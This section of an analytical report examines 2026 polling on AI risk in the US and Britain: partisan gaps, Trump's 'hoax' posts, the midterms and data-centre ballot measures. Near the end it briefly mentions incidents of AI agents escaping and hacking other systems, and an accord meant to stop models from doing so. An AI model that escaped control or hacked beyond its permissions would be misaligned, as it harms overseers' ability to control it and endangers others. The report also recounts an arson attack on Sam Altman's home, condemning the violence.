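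Politico's poll that same week found that 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups matched only on this most extreme answer. The Blaze also reported that 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk, and 29% and 27% a moderate one. In total, 72% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. People who are almost certain of disaster may be too convinced to take guidance from a party, or some of them may pick extreme answers to every question.

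Two YouGov polls from the same week seem to disagree about how worried Americans are about AI. The poll for CBS found that most Americans worried about AI harming people. The poll for The Economist found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks were "very serious". This is probably because the parties lean the same way but differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose that 70% of each party is concerned about AI, but that 45% of Democrats and only 20% of Republicans are very concerned. A poll that counts everyone who is concerned will show no gap between the parties, while one that counts only the very concerned will show a gap of 25 points.

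Responses also depend on the subject of the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, used the same wording to ask whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on each of thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. Some of its results appear below with those of other 2026 polls.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
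|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News, October |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 | ABC News, October |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov, September |
| Oppose a new data centre in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 | ABC News, October |
| Negative impact on the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 | Annenberg, June–July |
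| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News, October |
| Negative impact on jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 | Annenberg, June–July |
| Negative impact on children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | Annenberg, June–July |
| Negative impact on privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 | Annenberg, June–July |
| Positive impact on medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 | Annenberg, February–March |

The parties differ most over inequality, regulation and the environment, which they argued about long before AI, and least over privacy, children and medicine. The gap on extinction falls in between. Republicans worry more than Democrats about some issues, such as technology's effect on moral values, which concerned 75% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats in a YouGov survey from February and March 2026.

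The table also shows that the parties can differ widely even when majorities of both agree. Most Republicans and most Democrats think the government is regulating AI too little, but the gap between the parties is wider on this question than on extinction.

Democrats and Republicans agree most on general aims. In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten Americans, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans also gave more weight to competing with China.

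Support for independent safety standards must also include most Republicans. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet such standards even if it slowed development. Roughly a third of adults are Republicans, so most Republicans would be in favour even if the remaining 14% all belonged to the party. In Politico's poll, Trump's voters divided almost evenly on an actual pause, with 44% in favour and 40% for continuing. Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

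### What politicians told their supporters

In 2025 the Republican Party had no single position on AI for its voters to follow. Its business-friendly politicians were more likely than Democrats to oppose regulation, but its populists were increasingly at odds with the party's allies in Silicon Valley, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. That summer, nearly all Republican senators joined the Democrats to vote down the proposed ban on state AI laws.

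Party cues became much clearer in September 2026. Early that month, Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. On 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Trump said that people who wanted to slow AI were a negative force (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* reported that Trump published six posts about AI on Monday. He dismissed the idea that AI would "destroy the World" and compared it with the investigation into his links with Russia. He also accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". In another post he blamed the "hoax" on the "Radical Left" and likened it to their "Global Warming Scam", according to indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*. This was the clearest party cue, because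 Trump was telling Republicans that the warnings came from their opponents. The latest warnings had actually come from company staff and executives, including Elon Musk.

Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported the president. Johnson was milder, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A Republican could agree with that and still want safety rules. Later in the month, Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

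Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, gave a different cue on Tuesday 15 September as the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington forum where experts and lawmakers demanded a stronger response to AI. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, Common Dreams reported. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for compulsory safeguards and testing. A Republican following the news that week could therefore hear one prominent nationalist call the danger a hoax and another treat it as an emergency.

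In the midterm campaign, candidates from both parties debated data centres, regulation and jobs. Trump defended data centres as a source of local wealth and a way to beat China. But 58% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, which gave Republican candidates a reason not to repeat his case locally.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by October, when 26% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. The two parties had been about level in April. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

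### Whether the cues came before the split

Trump's posts can't have started the split, because Democrats were already seven points more likely than Republicans to be worried when Pew finished its 2026 interviews in June. In February and March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, a gap too large to be chance. The question did not name AI, so it doesn't show exactly when the split over AI extinction began, but a similar divide evidently existed six months before the posts.

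Earlier and vaguer cues may have mattered more. Democratic concern in Pew's surveys did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose five points in each of the next two years, after Trump had returned to office. Republican concern began to fall before his return, dropping four points from 2023 to 2024 and another five by June 2025.

People may also be judging whoever is in charge. In May 2023, under Biden, a Fox News poll found that 59% of Republicans lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Under Trump, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, a larger share than among Democrats. The questions differed, but the reversal suggests that some of the worry about AI comes from worry about the other party's president. If so, the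 gap between the parties could narrow or reverse under a Democratic president.

The "hoax" posts had no obvious immediate effect. Annenberg found that the share of Republicans who thought the government was regulating AI too little rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer. Ipsos asked a slightly different question in October and found 54%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Politico interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, some before the posts and some after. About half of the sample thought AI executives believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report.

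In October, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But people who like the president tend to approve of whatever he does, so these figures don't show that he persuaded anyone about the risk of extinction from AI.

### How the polarisation forecast has done

Herd correctly forecast the gap, but so far it has not opened in the way he expected. He feared that warnings which sounded too certain would make people on one side stop believing them. Between 2023 and 2026, conservatives heard some very certain warnings, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their concern about extinction stayed about the same. The warnings may not have persuaded conservatives, but there is no sign that they made them more sceptical.

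A commenter on Herd's 2024 essay predicted that Republicans would favour faster AI development and Democrats would favour safety. The prediction about Democrats looks about right. However, only 8% of all Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, so no more than about a quarter of Republicans can have said so. Many Republicans want AI development to continue, but that does not mean they want it to speed up.

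It is too early to say whether Republicans will come to treat AI risk as they treat climate change. Republican leaders had disputed climate science for years before the share of Republicans who believed the planet was warming fell sharply, whereas the October poll came only a month after Trump's posts. If YouGov's question about the end of the human race started to show concern falling among conservatives but not liberals, that would be good evidence of a similar shift.

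### Britain

The best British evidence by party comes from *The UK AI Compass*, whose survey took place in late 2025, before the staff warnings. Stone found that 2024 Labour voters who had since left the party were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to say the technology was moving too fast. The voters who left tended to go to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act, and to Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, if they didn't.

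Labour had lost between 13 and 24 points in every region since the election. Stone concludes that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", but a single survey can't show that AI caused any of Labour's losses. People who had lost faith in the government could easily have left Labour for other reasons and also doubted that anyone would protect them from AI.

British worry about AI does not closely follow the left-right divide. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred an argument for limiting the power of technology billionaires to a pro-business one. It was the only argument Stone found that appealed to both Reform and Green supporters. Sharing health service data with technology companies was more divisive. Labour's remaining voters tended to support it, but less strongly than the party's former voters tended to oppose it.

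Labour was in government at the time, so its remaining voters, like Republicans under Trump, supported the party in power. In both countries, these supporters were calmer about AI than people who had turned against the governing party or never supported it. However, Stone's comparison is about AI in general, and British voters may divide differently over the risk of extinction.

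## What the public wants done and what it does

Few Americans trusted either party on AI in autumn 2026, but most wanted AI to develop more slowly, and few wanted it to stop. Most people did little about AI themselves, except where someone proposed to build a data centre nearby.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Four pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported the largest majority, from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. The table compares that poll with the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times and the Politico poll in The Blaze.

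| Poll, September 2026 | Subject of the question | In favour of slowing | Not in favour | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow | About 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing | 13% a bad thing | 32% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Pausing AI development to reduce risks | 48% pause | 31% continue | 22% |

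Support seems to shrink as people are asked to back more drastic action, from saying that AI is moving too fast to wanting a pause, which means that somebody has to stop work. But the polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion. Among people who gave one, 65% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, 81% told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, and 61% told Politico's pollsters that they wanted a pause. By this measure, the slowdown is the most popular of the three, perhaps because people who liked the present speed could tell AP-NORC that it was "about right", but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to call a slowdown bad or say they weren't sure.

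In another September poll, only half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That poll came out before AP-NORC's interviews began, but it covered voters rather than all adults, so the 14-point gap between the two results doesn't show that more people came to hold this view within a fortnight.

The fourth poll, which YouGov conducted for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. This doesn't show whether they support the campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, since someone could want a permanent ban on it and still want to keep today's chatbots.

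### China, jobs and medicine

Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI to slow down, and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, so many must want both. The two are compatible if both countries slow down together, but some people may not have compared their answers. CBS News inferred from several separate answers that the lack of support for a complete stop came from the need to compete and hopes of medical discoveries.

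When the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. When AP-NORC let people rate each aim separately, slightly less than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, Boston 25 News reported. Far more gave that rating to human control and to protecting workers. Few people would object to developing anything "safely and responsibly", so the forced choice probably overstates how much they would give up for safety. Asking whether the United States should slow down if China did not would pose a harder choice.

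In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and concern about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. The poll can't show how mentioning jobs affects people's answers. That would require a randomised experiment that mentioned jobs, China or a new medicine to some people and not to others.

Most Americans don't expect to get the policies they want. In May, two thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Republicans, whose party held the White House, were about evenly divided.

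In Britain, two thirds of people told King's College London that they wanted AI regulated closely, even if that slowed its development. Britons may accept slower development more easily than Americans, since most of the leading companies are American.

### Using, protesting and giving

About half the public in each country uses AI, including many people who worry about it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who answered the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that she was deeply concerned about AI's effect on children but regularly used it to create assignments. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films and a future of driverless trucks, then said there was nothing he could do to control it. Fiske similarly found that most people worried about nuclear war but did nothing about it.

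Protests have stayed small. The march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. In October, a month after the staff warnings, a photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described "a small group" outside New York City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph is weak evidence, and people can care about an issue without protesting.

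Donations come from a committed minority. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wanted stricter AI rules, raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign for Congress in October 2025, and people on LessWrong asked others to donate to him, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. About 340 people could have given that much by each donating the legal maximum of $3,500 for a primary. Bores lost the primary after the AI industry's allies spent heavily against him.

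### Data centres

Opposing data centres is the only kind of action that large numbers of people have taken. On 3 November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to limit them. The result was less sweeping than that total makes it sound. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. A measure in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage.

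Few of the people who oppose data centres seem to be thinking about extinction. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed one in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, people most often mentioned the environment (28%). Others cited noise and other effects on the quality of life (15%) or the cost of electricity and water (10%). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, according to the researchers' own article, Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

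Voters could still slow AI down without meaning to. Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. But companies can build abroad, and models trained there would be no less dangerous to Americans. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

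### Whether AI decided votes in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and analysts disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres helped shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) pointed to Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents. Hashim, however, thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, also played down its effect, calling AI "literally the bottom option" in a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

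| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% chose it |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | 1%, the lowest of any option |
| Gallup, before the election | Importance of 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| CBS exit poll | Whether data centres were a major factor | Over half said yes |

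The last result, from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), seems to contradict the others, but it comes from a much easier question, since a voter can name any number of major factors but only one most important issue. In the same exit poll, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). "Over half" is modest by comparison. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

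The report on the August survey suggests that data centres affected the election without being voters' top priority. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the association remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. However, voters who had turned against the president for other reasons might then have turned against data centres because he was praising them. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates.

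President Trump's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for most of the Democrats' success. His approval stood at 38% in early exit polls, and about three quarters of voters were at least dissatisfied with the country's direction. Analysts could estimate how much the issue of AI added by comparing the vote gains of Democrats who campaigned on data centres with those of Democrats in similar districts who did not.

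Voters can give AI a low priority and still be unhappy about it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that warnings from AI executives about jobs and other risks had strengthened anxieties that began with social media. If he is right, the warnings affected the election indirectly by adding to a general distrust, and asking voters to name their most important issue wouldn't measure that effect.

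### The attack on Sam Altman's home

One man may have turned to violence because he feared extinction. When police arrested the 20-year-old suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, he was allegedly trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Officers reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in an online forum run by PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

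Many strangers approved. On Reddit, someone admired the thrower's skill, and Instagram users posting under their full names asked how to pay his bail. Transformer compared these reactions with the praise for Luigi Mangione, whom many young people treated as a folk hero after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. These comments come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how many Americans approved.

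One reason to think that warnings radicalise people is that someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may see burning down its offices as the lesser evil. Speakers sometimes draw that conclusion for their listeners. John Sherman, a video producer who now campaigns against human extinction from AI, once said on a podcast that the "proper reaction" would be to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. The Center for AI Safety, which had recently made him its director of public engagement, parted ways with him after the clips spread. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the companies shut down.

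The first argument on the other side is that such attacks are rare. Tens of millions of Americans have told pollsters that they fear AI could end the human race, and almost none have attacked anyone. The record of climate activism is similar. The people who cheered the attack in April may not have been thinking about extinction. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that it appealed to them as an attack on powerful AI billionaires who answer to nobody.

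Both sides may be right, since a message can be harmless to nearly everyone and still help push one unstable person towards violence. We can't tell from a single suspect how often that happens, and nobody knows what he would have done had he never read about AI. Transformer proposed political organising as a remedy, but the suspect had already found a campaign group, so contact with one is evidently not always enough.

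### How politicians responded

Some politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation before any poll had measured the public's reaction, so they were responding to his warning itself or to a public worry they already knew about. Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, had replied to his post with calls for laws on AI, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wanted a federal agency like those for aviation and nuclear power, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. The next day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that he was signing two AI bills, which the legislature must already have passed.

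On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary AI safety agreement at the White House. Six executives signed it, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it has four layers: a company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and stop them from accidentally hacking other systems, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees the process. Nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the executives "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

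Public opinion probably had some part in the timing of the agreement. Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and five weeks before an election he had a reason to be seen doing something. But the hacking incidents and the executives' own calls for restraint could also explain the timing. The content doesn't match public opinion, since most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and the agreement lets the industry police itself. Trump also ordered government agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". If the name catches on, polls about superintelligence will become harder to interpret.

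Congress had several AI bills to consider before the election. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set rules for the most advanced models, and the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so their makers could be liable for them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has since drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when their systems do something that would be unlawful if a person did it. The Republican-led Congress had declined to pass restrictions, and Democrats were planning many more bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

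Trahan gives public opinion as her reason. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she says that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The lists of top issues give little support to her claim about voters. But Blair Levin, a former official at the federal communications regulator, predicted in October that if Brown won in Ohio and the governor of Texas lost, everyone in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI was real, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Brown did win, and the governor did lose. Politicians act on what they believe voters meant, so the way people interpret an election can change AI policy even if few voters had AI in mind.

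It is less certain that any of the bills will become law. Hashim expects a strong bill that includes testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if the Democrats ended up with 56 seats, as looked possible the morning after the election, they would need only four Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) is more doubtful, because Trump can veto any bill and Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. It gives the best odds to measures on children's safety and chip exports, which already have support in both parties.

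Most people in Britain support regulating AI, but their support has had little visible effect on policy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. Ministers wanted technology companies to invest in Britain, and few voters were likely to change parties over a delayed AI bill.

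### How companies responded

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for government rules and a slower pace, but public opinion doesn't explain the change well. Majorities of Americans already supported a pause in 2023, and the companies did not slow down then. The new developments by September 2026 were the staff revolt and the incidents with escaped agents. The companies may also have influenced public opinion, since most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had heard that the companies wanted a slowdown before they said whether they wanted one themselves.

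Public pressure explains the companies' promises about electricity better. Residents themselves had been complaining about higher bills, and in March 2026 AI companies signed a White House pledge that data centres would not raise them. In August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who had welcomed data centres, froze new connections to the grid. Levin called this a reversal, but connection requests had also reached more than five times the grid's record demand, so engineers might have advised a freeze even if the public had supported AI.

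The industry's political spending is harder to interpret. The two largest networks of AI super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending then went to contested general election races, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which relied on an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept argued that the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt. However, Miller and colleagues reported that Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, had also largely withdrawn from general elections, even though it had no reason to hide from voters who agreed with it. AI companies' money also did not all support the same policies, since Anthropic had given $20 million to part of Public First's network, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to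 fix Dems' AI problem*.

Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation further, because they will not want to upset the new Congress and must prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028. Those reasons would apply even if AI had not influenced anyone's vote.
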